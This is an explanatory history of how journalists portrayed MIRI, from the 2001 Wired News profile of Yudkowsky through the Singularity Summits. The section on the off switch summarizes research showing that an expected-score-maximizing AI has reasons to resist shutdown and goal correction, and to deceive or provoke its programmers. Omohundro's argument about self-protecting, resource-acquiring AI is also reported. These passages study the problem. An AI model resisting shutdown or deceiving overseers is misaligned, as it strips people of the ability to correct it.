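# How journalists have portrayed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2001–2026

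## The institute behind the profiles, 2000–2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organization in Berkeley, California. Its staff argue that artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than people would, by default, cause human extinction, and they campaign for governments to stop companies from building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer and theorist who never attended high school, founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, when he was twenty. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Singularity Institute) until January 2013. Journalists have written about it since 2001, first as a fringe project, then as a small mathematics institute, and most recently as the organization behind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares.

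The institute's aims have changed several times. Accurate articles from 2001 and 2025 would describe nearly opposite goals, so the date of an article matters when checking its accuracy.

### From speeding AI up to making it friendly

The Singularity in the old name is a supposed point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested how it might come about. An AI skilled at designing AI would improve itself, the improved version would do the same, and the process would run quickly from below human ability to far above it. The result would be a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at every mental task.

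In 2000 MIRI's founders wanted to reach greater-than-human intelligence quickly. In the institute's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon, the chief executive, explained that they had assumed it would bring greater-than-human morality with it. Yudkowsky then looked into the matter and decided that he had been completely wrong.

The accounts date this change of mind differently. Bourgon puts it around 2003, and the history on MIRI's website puts it between 2000 and 2003. In his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky describes a moment in late 2002 when he looked back on the AI proposals he had made in 1997. But the worry about a machine's goals predates all of these dates except 2000. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology, the institute's tax filings for 2000 to 2006 listed its purpose as "Create a Friendly,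 self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In June 2001, Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the first full version of a treatise that tried to describe the design of a benevolent artificial mind.

The institute used "friendly" as a technical term for a superintelligence built to want what is good for people, regardless of how pleasant it was to deal with. The institute also planned to build one itself, and in July 2001 it began work on Flare, a programming language for that purpose, which it cancelled in 2003. A reporter in 2001 could therefore have accurately described the institute as both rushing to build superintelligence and worrying about whether it would be kind. Researchers now usually call this concern alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what its makers intend, but that term came into use more than a decade after the institute was founded.

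In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area under Tyler Emerson, who had become executive director the previous year. From 2006 to 2012 it put much of its effort into building an audience. Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of essays on reasoning, morality and AI, which led to the website LessWrong and the community whose members call themselves rationalists. The institute also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Michael Vassar took over from Emerson and was president from 2009 to 2012. Luke Muehlhauser, executive director from 2011 to 2015, made the management more professional and shifted the institute's focus from outreach to research. Yudkowsky is prominent in the press but has left the running of the institute to others for most of its history.

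### A new name and a mathematical programme

In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organization, acquired the Summit. The following month, MIRI (2013) explained that it had also agreed to change its own name to prevent confusion between the two brands. The announcement mentions only the acquisition of the conference and the agreement to rename, though some later summaries describe a sale of the name. Researchers had also told the institute that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" was deliberately bland.

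The mathematical work began shortly before the institute changed its name. In November 2012, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, spent a week on logic and probability (MIRI, 2013). More workshops followed, then a research agenda called agent foundations in 2014. It covers how an ideal reasoner should make decisions, reason about itself and accept correction. Textbook models usually place the reasoner outside the world it thinks about, like a chess player above the board. MIRI's researchers studied what changes when the reasoner is part of that world and smaller than it. One result was logical induction (2016), a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements.

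Nate Soares became executive director in June 2015 and introduced the work to an online audience that month in *I am Nate Soares, AMA*, describing it as the study of technical problems in long-term AI safety. He has never claimed that it was directly useful to engineers. He called the aim "deconfusion", or learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He compared the field to physics when Michael Faraday had hundreds of pages of laboratory notes on electricity and James Clerk Maxwell had not yet reduced them to a few equations. The comparison presupposes that someone will do the same for AI safety, and an outsider in 2015 had little basis for judging whether anyone would.

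### Why a machine might resist its off switch

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a problem in agent foundations, using an AI that always picks the action with the highest expected score on some goal. The AI scores nothing more once it stops running, so almost any goal, even a harmless one, gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. It also has a reason to resist correction. If the programmers notice that they specified the wrong goal and try to replace it, the AI rates the change by its current goal, and by that measure the change is a loss. The AI doesn't need to hate or fear anyone to resist. Understanding what its programmers meant doesn't help either, because its score does not depend on what they meant.

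An obvious fix is to reward the AI for shutting down, but the size of the reward is a problem. Soares and colleagues modelled this in three steps: the AI acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again. The AI gets its ordinary score unless they press the button, in which case it gets a fixed reward for stopping.

In an invented example, ordinary work is worth 100 points and there is a 50 percent chance that the programmers press the shutdown button. The AI can put 10 points' worth of effort into deceiving them, which cuts the chance to 10 percent, or into provoking them, which raises it to 90 percent. If the shutdown reward is zero, the AI expects 0.9 × 90 = 81 points from deceiving them and 0.5 × 100 = 50 from behaving honestly.

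| Reward for shutting down | Behave honestly | Deceive the programmers | Provoke the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | **81** | 9 |
| 200 | 150 | 101 | **189** |
| 100 | **100** | 91 | 99 |

If the AI gets a low reward for being turned off, it tricks people into leaving it on, and if the reward is high, it may deliberately do something harmful so that they turn it off. Soares and colleagues proved both results in general for actions of this type. They also showed that in their simple model both incentives disappear when the reward equals the most the AI could have got by continuing to run, because it is then indifferent to whether the button is pressed.

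"Corrigibility" sets a stricter requirement than indifference, since an AI that does not care about its shutdown button has no reason to repair it. A corrigible AI, as the paper defines it, tolerates and preferably helps with attempts to alter or stop it, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and makes sure that any new AI it builds is also corrigible. The researchers knew of no scoring rule that met all their requirements, even for the toy problem. They also rejected simply penalizing deception, because the AI would then have a reason to look for tricks that the penalty did not cover. They wrote that a designer whose toaster burns bread should not add a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

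According to *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online explanation of the paper, the results follow from expected-utility maximization (the rule of picking the highest expected score) and need no exotic ideas about minds. This is a strength of the argument, but a critic can accept the algebra and still doubt that the AI systems companies train will behave like maximizers of a fixed score. Soares and colleagues assumed such a maximizer. They also said that the difficulty arises only for an AI with enough autonomy and general intelligence to think of disabling its button, and that nobody had such an AI in 2015.

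### Secrecy, then publicity

In 2017 MIRI's leaders grew more worried that smarter-than-human AI might come soon, and they added a second line of research that relied on engineers and experimental software. They then stopped publishing most of what they found. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them. He argued that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders and took time to explain, and that a real insight into alignment might also help other people build more powerful AI sooner. He added that researchers reported thinking more freely when they didn't expect to share their work.

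He also listed drawbacks, including that MIRI would find it harder to recruit and that donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI the first prominent organization in the field to take such a step. People writing about MIRI after that could see little of its research.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Bourgon quoted the passage in MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, where he announced that policy and communications would probably rank above research from then on. Bourgon, previously chief operating officer, had become chief executive in autumn 2023, when Soares became president.

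In 2018 Soares had insisted that alignment research "really genuinely" did not mean outreach, so this was close to a reversal. Bourgon gave two reasons. Hope of finding a technical solution in time had shrunk, partly because the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some at MIRI had expected. The public and politicians had also turned out to be more willing to listen than MIRI had thought. He reported that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a 2023 United States Senate forum by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

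MIRI's new objective, stated in its *2024 Communications Strategy*, was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems) worldwide. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) referred to agreements to hold development back "for a very long time". This differs from opposing superintelligence forever, though a hurried article can easily blur the two. Bourgon's update notes that he and his colleagues would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. They asked for an international halt until people understand such systems far better and can secure them, or, failing that, an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to impose a halt later.

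Lisa Thiergart, a colleague at MIRI, added a dissent to the update, arguing that research remained MIRI's real advantage and that government advisers and AI companies would respond better to technical evidence than to philosophical argument. A reader who replied to the post criticized its pessimism, estimating that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment and arguing that this was a weak basis for concluding that the problem cannot be solved in time. MIRI's researchers also disagreed about timing. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of them, the median guess was nine years until AI with general human-level ability, and one respondent said fifty-two.

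MIRI added a technical governance team, which in 2025 drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book on 16 September that year.

### Four questions for a profile

Readers can compare articles about the institute by looking at how each journalist describes the founder, where they say the institute's money comes from, which supporters and skeptics they consult, and how much of the institute's argument they explain.

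A journalist writing a profile needs a character and a scene, and Yudkowsky, who skipped high school, started an institute at twenty and later wrote a popular Harry Potter fan novel, makes an easy character. The science journalist John Horgan's interview with him for *Scientific American*, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, begins with a question about what he tells people at parties. Yudkowsky replied that, depending on the party, he calls himself a decision theorist, a cofounder of MIRI or a writer of fiction. Horgan then asked about his favourite AI film. These questions are reasonable ways to get a person talking, but they take up space in the article.

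Journalists may name a famous donor, but they seldom report what share of the institute's budget that donor covered, or when. Most reporters cannot judge a theorem, so they ask an expert, and how credible the institute appears then depends heavily on which expert responds. From 2018, even a willing expert had little recent work from the institute to read.

Shortening usually damages the argument most. The off-switch argument takes a few steps and rests on a premise that readers should see stated. If a reporter reduces it to the claim that an AI might refuse to let anyone turn it off, it sounds like the plot of a film, and readers are likely to assume the AI is malicious, which Soares and colleagues took care not to suggest.

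## Wired News, April 2001: a 21-year-old and his treatise

On 18 April 2001 Yudkowsky invited the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped technology would free humans from their biological limits, to comment on a first version of his treatise on friendly AI. It had taken him eight months and came to 740 kilobytes (*"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, 2001), or around 120,000 words at six characters per word. The institute launched the treatise in June as *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.

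Wired News published an article on the draft about fifteen hours later, at 2 a.m. Pacific time. Declan McCullagh, who wrote the article, also ran Politech, a mailing list on politics and technology. Eugene Leitl forwarded the article to the Extropians list the same day, and his copy has 37 paragraphs.

### From the SAT score to saving the world

The title of McCullagh's (2001) *Making HAL Your Pal* refers to the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The article opens with a person who "has devoted his young life" to planning for computers far smarter than people. One paragraph describes the danger that a sufficiently smart computer able to harm humans, through nanotechnology or some unexpected means, might decide that it doesn't need them or want them around. One sentence describes the remedy, which is to make "friendliness" as much a part of the AI as genes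 are of people.

McCullagh then returns to Yudkowsky, a "self-proclaimed 'genius'" living in Atlanta who had opted out of both high school and college. Yudkowsky believed that unfriendly AI might arrive as early as the next day, which left no time for a traditional adolescence. McCullagh adds that he was bright enough for school, citing his self-reported score of 1410 on the SAT, the American college admission test, a little below the average for students at Stanford or MIT. The article doesn't mention that Yudkowsky got this score at the age of eleven. A 1410 is a good result for a school-leaver and an extraordinary one for a child, so leaving out his age makes the best evidence for the word "genius" look like mild evidence against it.

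The next four paragraphs are about the Singularity. McCullagh credits the mathematician John von Neumann with apparently coining the term and the novelist Vernor Vinge with popularizing it in the 1980s. Yudkowsky had found the idea at eleven, on page 47 of Vinge's *True Names*, and knew at once what he would do with his life. McCullagh then calls him a committed activist who is trying to speed the Singularity's arrival, and supports this with a line from one of his essays: "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them."

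McCullagh brings in experts only after this. He writes that academics don't seem interested and quotes an unnamed "well-known researcher": "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." He doesn't say what this person worked on or how much of the draft they had read. It may not have been much, since the draft was 120,000 words long and had been out for less than a day.

Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, was skeptical on the record. He thought building a reasonably intelligent system was so enormously hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy. He was right about how hard AI was in 2001, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because the difficulty of building a thing is a poor guide to the difficulty of controlling it. Soares and colleagues couldn't fully solve even a toy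 version of the off-switch problem, which counts somewhat against "relatively easy". But their result concerns idealized agents and can't settle Halevy's guess about how the matter would look once intelligent machines existed. Ten paragraphs later, Yudkowsky gives his own answer, telling McCullagh that if AI is fifty years away, there are fifty years in which to plan for it.

Between the two, McCullagh recites Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and cites a 1993 essay on them by Roger Clarke of the Australian National University. He also gives three examples of Yudkowsky's readiness to believe the end was near. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if the next day's sunrise were the last before machines turned the Earth and Sun into computing elements. He had estimated a 5 percent chance that the Singularity would start when one researcher switched on a program. When the makers of an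 AI program called Webmind announced that they might shut it down, he asked a mailing list whether anyone had tried telling the program it was about to die.

The philosopher John Searle appears near the end as another skeptic, for his view that a machine only manipulates symbols and understands nothing. His famous objection to the idea of a thinking machine has little bearing on whether a machine could be dangerous, because a program could disassemble the planet without understanding what it was doing.

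The last two paragraphs return to Yudkowsky. McCullagh writes that, "like a character from science fiction", Yudkowsky sees his efforts as humanity's only hope. The article ends by quoting an autobiographical essay in which Yudkowsky says he can save the world because "I'm the only one who can make the effort".

### Counting the paragraphs

Sorting the 37 paragraphs by their main subject gives these totals.

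| Main subject | Paragraphs |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: his life, beliefs and hopes | 14 |
| The Singularity and its followers | 5 |
| Outside opinion on AI and on the treatise | 6 |
| Friendly AI and rules for machines | 12 |

Three of the fourteen paragraphs on Yudkowsky could fit other categories. One describes him writing the treatise, another his hope of showing it to academics, and a third his view of how soon the Singularity might come. Moving them would leave eleven and make the last row the largest.

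That row makes the article look better than it is, however. Four of its twelve paragraphs are about Asimov and Clarke, four are about the institute's plans for guidelines and code, and one says that some form of AI will probably exist eventually. The remaining three cover what friendly AI is and why anyone would need it. Two of these are the short statements of danger and remedy near the top, and the third is a remark by Yudkowsky that any "damn fool" can design an AI that is friendly if nothing goes wrong.

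Nobody in the article vouches for the institute, and its director, Brian Atkins, appears only as the credited photographer of Yudkowsky's picture. Money doesn't come up either, although the institute had just become a tax-exempt charity and was asking for donations. Yudkowsky had told readers about both on a news page run by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization.

### An activist in a hurry

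McCullagh was right that Yudkowsky wanted to hasten the Singularity. A notice on the Foresight Institute's page says the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose is to "directly implement the Singularity" by building the first AI to surpass humans. But McCullagh's article leaves out the motive. In a message to the Extropians in January 2001, Yudkowsky gave the 150,000 people who die around the world every day as a main moral reason for the Singularity. Someone who thinks a superintelligence could end those deaths has a more ordinary reason to hurry than siding with machines against people.

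The "Us or Them" quotation is less secure as evidence of what Yudkowsky thought that April, because McCullagh neither names nor dates the essay it comes from. Atkins (2001), writing to the Extropians on the evening the article appeared, warned that many of the documents on Yudkowsky's website were partly out of date, and that anything Yudkowsky hadn't revised since the previous autumn certainly was. The January message also lists opinions that had already changed. Yudkowsky had once thought that a superintelligence would be friendly without additional effort, but now he thought the effort could be necessary. He had also moved his date for the Singularity from 2025 to 2008.

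McCullagh wasn't the only person to read Yudkowsky this way. The January message came from an argument that began when a member of the list wrote that, in Yudkowsky's view, the fate of humanity did not matter once a superintelligence existed. A second member objected that Yudkowsky surely meant "human-ness" and cared a great deal about people now living. Yudkowsky thanked the second member for putting it better than he had.

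Later profiles tell a conversion story in which the impatient young Yudkowsky sets out to build superintelligence, sees his error and tries to stop everyone else. He wrote much of that plot himself in the essay series *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, which includes "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth" and "My Naturalistic Awakening". On his personal website, he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person who happens to have the same name. The January message suggests a slower change. By the time McCullagh wrote about him, he no longer believed that AI would become friendly on its own, but he still wanted to reach superintelligence quickly.

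His political views changed more in later years, and by 2024 his institute was asking governments to intervene. In the draft's policy chapter, the headings for regulation and relinquishment (giving up a technology altogether) are each followed by a minus sign, and the heading for "selective support" is followed by a plus. On the day of the article, he told McCullagh that he saw a good chance of the government interfering and messing up the Singularity.

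### "Too much about me"

That forecast comes from an email that Yudkowsky sent McCullagh a few hours after publication. *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (Yudkowsky, 2001) contains the excerpt that McCullagh circulated on Politech with Yudkowsky's permission. Yudkowsky praised the title and the page's summary but said that his worry started with the first sentence. He felt there was too much about him, who had produced the treatise and whether he was a nice person, and nothing about what friendly AI specifically proposed. He wrote that he would rather "turn grey and faceless" than let his life story get in the institute's way.

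Yudkowsky was mostly right about the article. Between eleven and fourteen paragraphs are about him and three are about the idea, and none of the three describes a mechanism. He overstated his case in saying that the article had nothing on what the Singularity is. McCullagh defines it as the point at which progress accelerates so sharply that prediction becomes futile.

Yudkowsky suggested ideas McCullagh could have used instead, including "probabilistic supergoals". A supergoal is an AI's topmost goal, which all its other goals serve. If the supergoal is probabilistic, the AI, roughly speaking, treats its current description of the goal as a best guess and corrections from its programmers as evidence about what the goal should have been. Such an AI would have a reason to listen when told it has the wrong goal, whereas the fixed maximizer in the off-switch problem has a reason to resist. The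 idea would have fitted into a paragraph, and a reader with some knowledge of cognitive science could have begun to argue with it.

His other suggestion was a single sentence, "Friendliness is not imposed, it's what the AI *wants* to do". Its absence did more damage than the number of paragraphs. McCullagh introduces Asimov by remarking that rules holding smart computers to human-approved limits are nothing new, so his readers would take friendly AI for a longer version of the Three Laws. The draft's contents list suggests a different approach, with an interlude called "Beyond the adversarial attitude", another on film clichés about AI, and a section arguing that selfishness is an evolved trait that a machine need not share.

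The omission is easier to forgive because the reporter had only a day with such a text. But a short version was possible, since two weeks later the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website published *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a brief introduction that uses the machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator* as examples of unfriendly AI.

Yudkowsky did not object to the anonymous researcher being quoted and said that a distinguished scientist's hostility neither proved nor disproved a controversial theory. The demand for code annoyed him much more. He wrote that the institute had no code, said so everywhere, and was begging people for the money to start. McCullagh had printed Yudkowsky's admission that "We don't have the code yet", but sixteen paragraphs after the researcher's jibe and without the explanation about money.

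### The Extropians answer

Readers of the Extropians list knew Yudkowsky and had the treatise's full table of contents. Even so, Leitl, who had forwarded the article, sided with the anonymous researcher and told Yudkowsky that nothing convinces better than a "killer demo". This suggests that the outside world's indifference was not due to a lack of detail.

Adrian Tymes (2001) agreed. Months earlier, perhaps more than a year, he had offered to help build Flare, the institute's planned programming language. Yudkowsky had asked him to wait for the notes, and he was still waiting. Tymes couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky had mismanaged the notes or never written them, but thought either was a bad sign for the project. Even so, he thought the system had promise, and that the sudden publicity might bring helpers who would soon leave if they had nothing to work from.

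Yudkowsky replied that he was the institute's only full-time worker and was too busy with friendly AI to write anything up on Flare. But when Ben Goertzel, the researcher behind Webmind, had asked how to make his system friendly, Yudkowsky had sent him a paper with diagrams in about a week. Webmind then collapsed, and the institute lost its prospective test case. McCullagh mentioned Webmind only as a program that Yudkowsky thought someone should warn of its death, and didn't tell readers that the institute had been about to try its ideas on it.

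In a second message, Tymes wrote that he had been volunteering to be the full-time person Flare needed, and that funding wasn't the only way to get one. This is the best objection to what Yudkowsky had told McCullagh about money, because Tymes was offering the programming time that money would have bought but couldn't start without a specification. Atkins conceded part of the point that evening, saying the institute would consider a full-time volunteer. He also said that it planned to start coding its AI late that year in Python, an existing language, and could manage without Flare.

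The argument went on for days and moved steadily away from the treatise. Matthew Gingell (2001), a student who had written a compiler, pressed Yudkowsky to explain Flare and told him to accomplish something that could speak for itself or "get used to answering questions about the vision". Yudkowsky answered that he would happily discuss friendly AI, the vision he had already written up. Gingell declined, writing that working out what kind of airbag to put on "an imaginary hydrogen bomb" was handwaving on top of handwaving.

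So the complaint about the article was fair, but Yudkowsky's remedy might not have worked. Tymes and Gingell could read as much about probabilistic supergoals as they liked, but they wanted to talk about the programming language. Halevy had told McCullagh much the same thing more politely. People who built software didn't yet treat the safety of a machine that nobody knew how to make as a subject.

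### What later writers could reuse

Yudkowsky blamed some of the trouble on inexperience and resolved to phrase his quotations better, but he couldn't do much about his biography, which was more unusual than anything a reporter could quickly extract from the treatise. A member of the Extropians list who signed as Arctic Fox (2001) mentioned that people on SL4, another mailing list, had been discussing how the institute should handle the media.

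The 2001 article already portrays Yudkowsky as a prodigy, although it weakens the effect by leaving out how old he was when he got his SAT score. He helped keep the score in circulation by mentioning it in his email to McCullagh, where he says he doesn't rely on an "absurdly high SAT score at age eleven." He later played it down in an essay on the website Read the Sequences, writing that his scores were high for an eleven-year-old but wouldn't have beaten his parents' scores as adults.

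Journalists' interest in his lack of diplomas lasted longer. McCullagh presents it as a principled choice by someone who expected the world to change too soon for school to matter. In an interview years later, Horgan asked whether college is overrated.

McCullagh frames the article mainly through science fiction. The phrase appears in five paragraphs, applied to Yudkowsky's reading, to Vinge, to Asimov, to Yudkowsky's "earnest hopefulness" and to Yudkowsky himself. Some of this is plain reporting, since a novel did give Yudkowsky the idea. The last two uses are judgements, and they let McCullagh cast doubt on the argument without finding a fault in it.

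McCullagh puts the saviour quote last, where readers are most likely to remember it. He didn't have to exaggerate, because the words are Yudkowsky's own. If the email had reached him before publication, he could have included a line in which Yudkowsky says he isn't necessarily acting because he expects to succeed, only because he sees no course with better odds.

The article doesn't use the religious language of later coverage, such as the New York Times profile of September 2025, which portrays Yudkowsky as a prophet. A religious comparison had already been made among the Extropians. In March 2001 Yudkowsky wrote to them that a person can go so far beyond his critics that he is more likely than they are to spot the flaws in his own ideology. A member posting as GBurch1 (2001) conceded that this might be true, but said he couldn't see how to tell it apart from the sense of invincibility that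 paranoids and religious fundamentalists feel.

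## The Singularity Summits in the press, 2006–2012

Five years after Yudkowsky complained that the Wired News article had too much about him in it, the institute's annual Singularity Summit gave reporters someone else to write about. Its star speaker was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicts that computers will overtake human intelligence and that people will merge with them. Kurzweil was famous and gave dates for his predictions. Reporters often treated the Singularity as his idea and the institute as the organization that ran the conference.

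### A coming-out party

The first Summit was a free one-day event at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. The institute organized it with Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, and the venture capitalist Peter Thiel helped fund it. The press release, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006), gave reporters two definitions of the Singularity. The organizers defined it as a "hypothesized creation of superintelligence", and they quoted Kurzweil, who defined it as a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly.

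Tom Abate previewed the meeting in the San Francisco Chronicle on 12 May under the headline "Smarter than thou?". He called it a "Bay Area coming-out party for the tech-inspired philosophy called transhumanism". Transhumanists want people to use technology to go beyond their biological limits, as the Extropians on Yudkowsky's old mailing list did. The label suited Kurzweil well but the institute less so, because people with no interest in living forever could share its concern about a machine's goals. The line under the headline did mention machines "more powerful than their creators". Abate previewed the second Summit under a drier headline, "Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence".

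Bloggers covered the Singularity Summit at Stanford more fully than newspapers did. Fight Aging! complained in its *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* that the mainstream media were still typing up their notes. The posts it quotes report Kurzweil's forecasts, including a $1,000 computer with the power of a human brain by 2020 and artificial blood that would let people sit at the bottom of a swimming pool for an hour. None of the quoted passages mentions Yudkowsky or a danger from AI, although a life-extension website would naturally choose posts about longer lives. One of the posts, which reports more than 1,800 filled seats and another 1,000 people on the waiting list, was written by Kurzweil's publicist, according to *Is the singularity near?* (2006), an attendee's post on the blog Science and Reason.

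That blogger thought three talks were worth hearing: Kurzweil's, one by Sebastian Thrun of Stanford's AI laboratory, and one by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who said the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. The blogger agreed and saw little "science" in the ideas so far. The institute appears only in a list of links at the end, as one of the Summit's main sponsors.

### Three theories with one name

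The second Summit took place on 8 and 9 September 2007 at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. The institute's director, Emerson (2007), explained in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* that tickets cost only $50 because the aim was to raise awareness. In *The Singularity Summit 2007*, Steve Omohundro (2007), a computer scientist who spoke at the event and sat on the institute's advisory board, counted about 1,000 people and more than 40 media outlets. Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, put the audience at about 600.

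Bailey's report, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007), has a joking title but explains far more than McCullagh did. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil each appear in three of its 22 paragraphs. Bailey introduces Yudkowsky as a cofounder of the institute and then reports what he said, without mentioning his age or schooling.

Yudkowsky told the audience that people used "Singularity" for three different theories. The school he called Event Horizon comes from Vernor Vinge, who could not imagine a future shaped by minds as far beyond ours as ours are beyond an ant's. Accelerationists such as Kurzweil expect exponential progress in information technology to bring the Singularity before 2050. The Intelligence Explosion school expects the runaway self-improvement that I. J. Good had described. To give a sense of scale, Yudkowsky said that a mind running a million times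 faster than a human brain could do a year's thinking every 31 seconds.

An objection to one of these theories may not apply to another. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, pointed out at the Summit that world economic output had grown by a steady 1.6 percent a year over the past century, which is a problem for accelerationists. Kurzweil replied that his claim was mainly about information technology, and that output figures don't capture how much better products have become. Norvig's point does little to weaken Good's argument, because the growth rate of an economy run by humans is weak evidence of what a self-improving machine would do. Readers who thought Kurzweil and Yudkowsky held the same theory would think Norvig had answered both.

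The writer Kevin Kelly made a better objection to the intelligence explosion in his essay "Thinkism". He argued that faster thinking doesn't speed up research much, because experiments depend on processes such as cell metabolism that take a fixed time. The institute's media director, Michael Anissimov, eventually wrote a reply, which the institute summarized in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). He argued that a smarter mind could have better insights, break problems into parts, speed up experiments, and run many of them at once. His reply partly assumes what Kelly doubted, since Kelly thought some experiments could not go faster. But Kelly's main example was extending human life, and a machine wouldn't have to cure ageing to be dangerous.

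### What Bailey made of the warning

Bailey wrote that the institute's chief goal was to make sure that smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. His best explanation of why it might not be was Omohundro's argument that self-improving AI would behave like the perfectly rational agents of economic theory. It would use resources efficiently, protect itself, acquire more resources and look for creative ways to satisfy its goals. Bailey concluded that a "relentless utility maximizer" might well be unfriendly to less efficient humans. *Corrigibility* made a similar argument eight years later. Bailey called Omohundro a computer scientist and didn't mention that he was on the institute's advisory board, so readers would have taken him for an independent source.

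Ben Goertzel, the researcher behind Webmind, now planned to raise self-improving AI "babies" in virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users could teach them. Bailey asked what would happen if one became superintelligent with "the emotional and moral stability of a teenage boy", a worry the institute shared. Bailey named Goertzel's company, Novamente, but did not mention that Goertzel was also the institute's director of research, apparently because he didn't know. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates Goertzel's appointment to that same month.

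Yudkowsky added that a difficulty would remain even if programmers could give a machine any values they liked. He asked the audience to imagine which values the ancient Greeks would have chosen. Bailey took him to mean that machines with those values would have vetoed a civilization that outlawed slavery and gave women rights.

James Hughes, who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, suggested letting only governments own dangerous AI, as with nuclear weapons. Bailey rejected this because he thought governments were dangerous themselves and unlikely to stop everyone else from building AI in secret. If so, he wrote, people should "hope for and support" the Singularity Institute's efforts to create friendly AI first. He didn't say how the institute would do this, what it had produced or who funded it. His doubt about stopping secret projects also counts against the international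 halt that MIRI now wants.

The Associated Press gave a shorter version of the warning. Its report, which Fox News ran as *Scientists Fear Day Computers Become Smarter Than Humans*, mentions AI researchers at the Summit who wanted ethical guidelines to ensure that the advances helped people. It quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, one of the speakers, as saying "We and our world won't be us anymore". Readers could learn that experts were uneasy, but a call for guidelines suggests that the experts know how to make the machines safe and only need to agree on the rules, while the institute's point was that nobody knew how to make them safe.

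### Kurzweil's optimism and Yudkowsky's worry

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky disagreed about who or what would become superintelligent. As Bailey explained it, Kurzweil expected people to add so much computing power to their own minds that they would become the superintelligence, so AI would not take over the world. Yudkowsky was thinking of a separate machine that would pursue whatever goals its builders managed to give it, and he feared they would get the goals wrong.

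Reporters understandably merged them. The speakers appeared at the same conference and used the same word, and the institute's press release quoted Kurzweil. Yudkowsky distinguished the three theories on stage in 2007 but finished by saying that they "support each other". The contrast between an optimist and a pessimist was also less sharp than it later became. In *Revenge of the nerds*, The Independent's report on the 2010 Summit, Kurzweil's good future depends on people first avoiding the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

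Yudkowsky could sound like Kurzweil. Shortly before the 2007 Summit, he was a guest on Coast to Coast AM, a late-night American radio show known for covering the paranormal and conspiracy theories. According to the show's summary, *Artificial Intelligence & The Singularity*, he expected AI to be ethical and to help humanity develop new capabilities. The summary mentions no danger, but it's only a few sentences long. He may have said that AI would be ethical if its makers took care, and the show's staff may have left out the condition.

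He was more cautious than Kurzweil about timing. In 2001 he had expected the Singularity around 2008, but now he doubted estimates of 2020 to 2030 because nobody understood the human mind well enough. At the Summit a few days later, the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss said that AI would almost certainly arrive in less than ten years.

In the show's first hour, the host had interviewed the author Jim Marrs about "psychic spies", the United States military's attempts to gather intelligence by clairvoyance. Marrs also commented on the North American Union, a supposed plan to merge the United States with its neighbours. The institute's founder appeared after Marrs, even though the institute could attract Google's director of research as a speaker in 2007. He was there partly to promote the Summit, and a show like that would give him time to do so.

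### A revival meeting and a jellyfish

John Horgan debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Summit in San Jose and later, in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, called the event "a revival meeting for the faithful". He used religion to cast doubt on the event, as McCullagh had used science fiction to cast doubt on Yudkowsky in 2001. Horgan was criticizing Kurzweil's promise of immortality, and he cited a run of failed treatments for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Those failures are good evidence against Kurzweil's medical timetable but have nothing to do with whether a machine's goals would be safe. Even so, the phrase "the faithful" includes everyone at the Summit, including its hosts.

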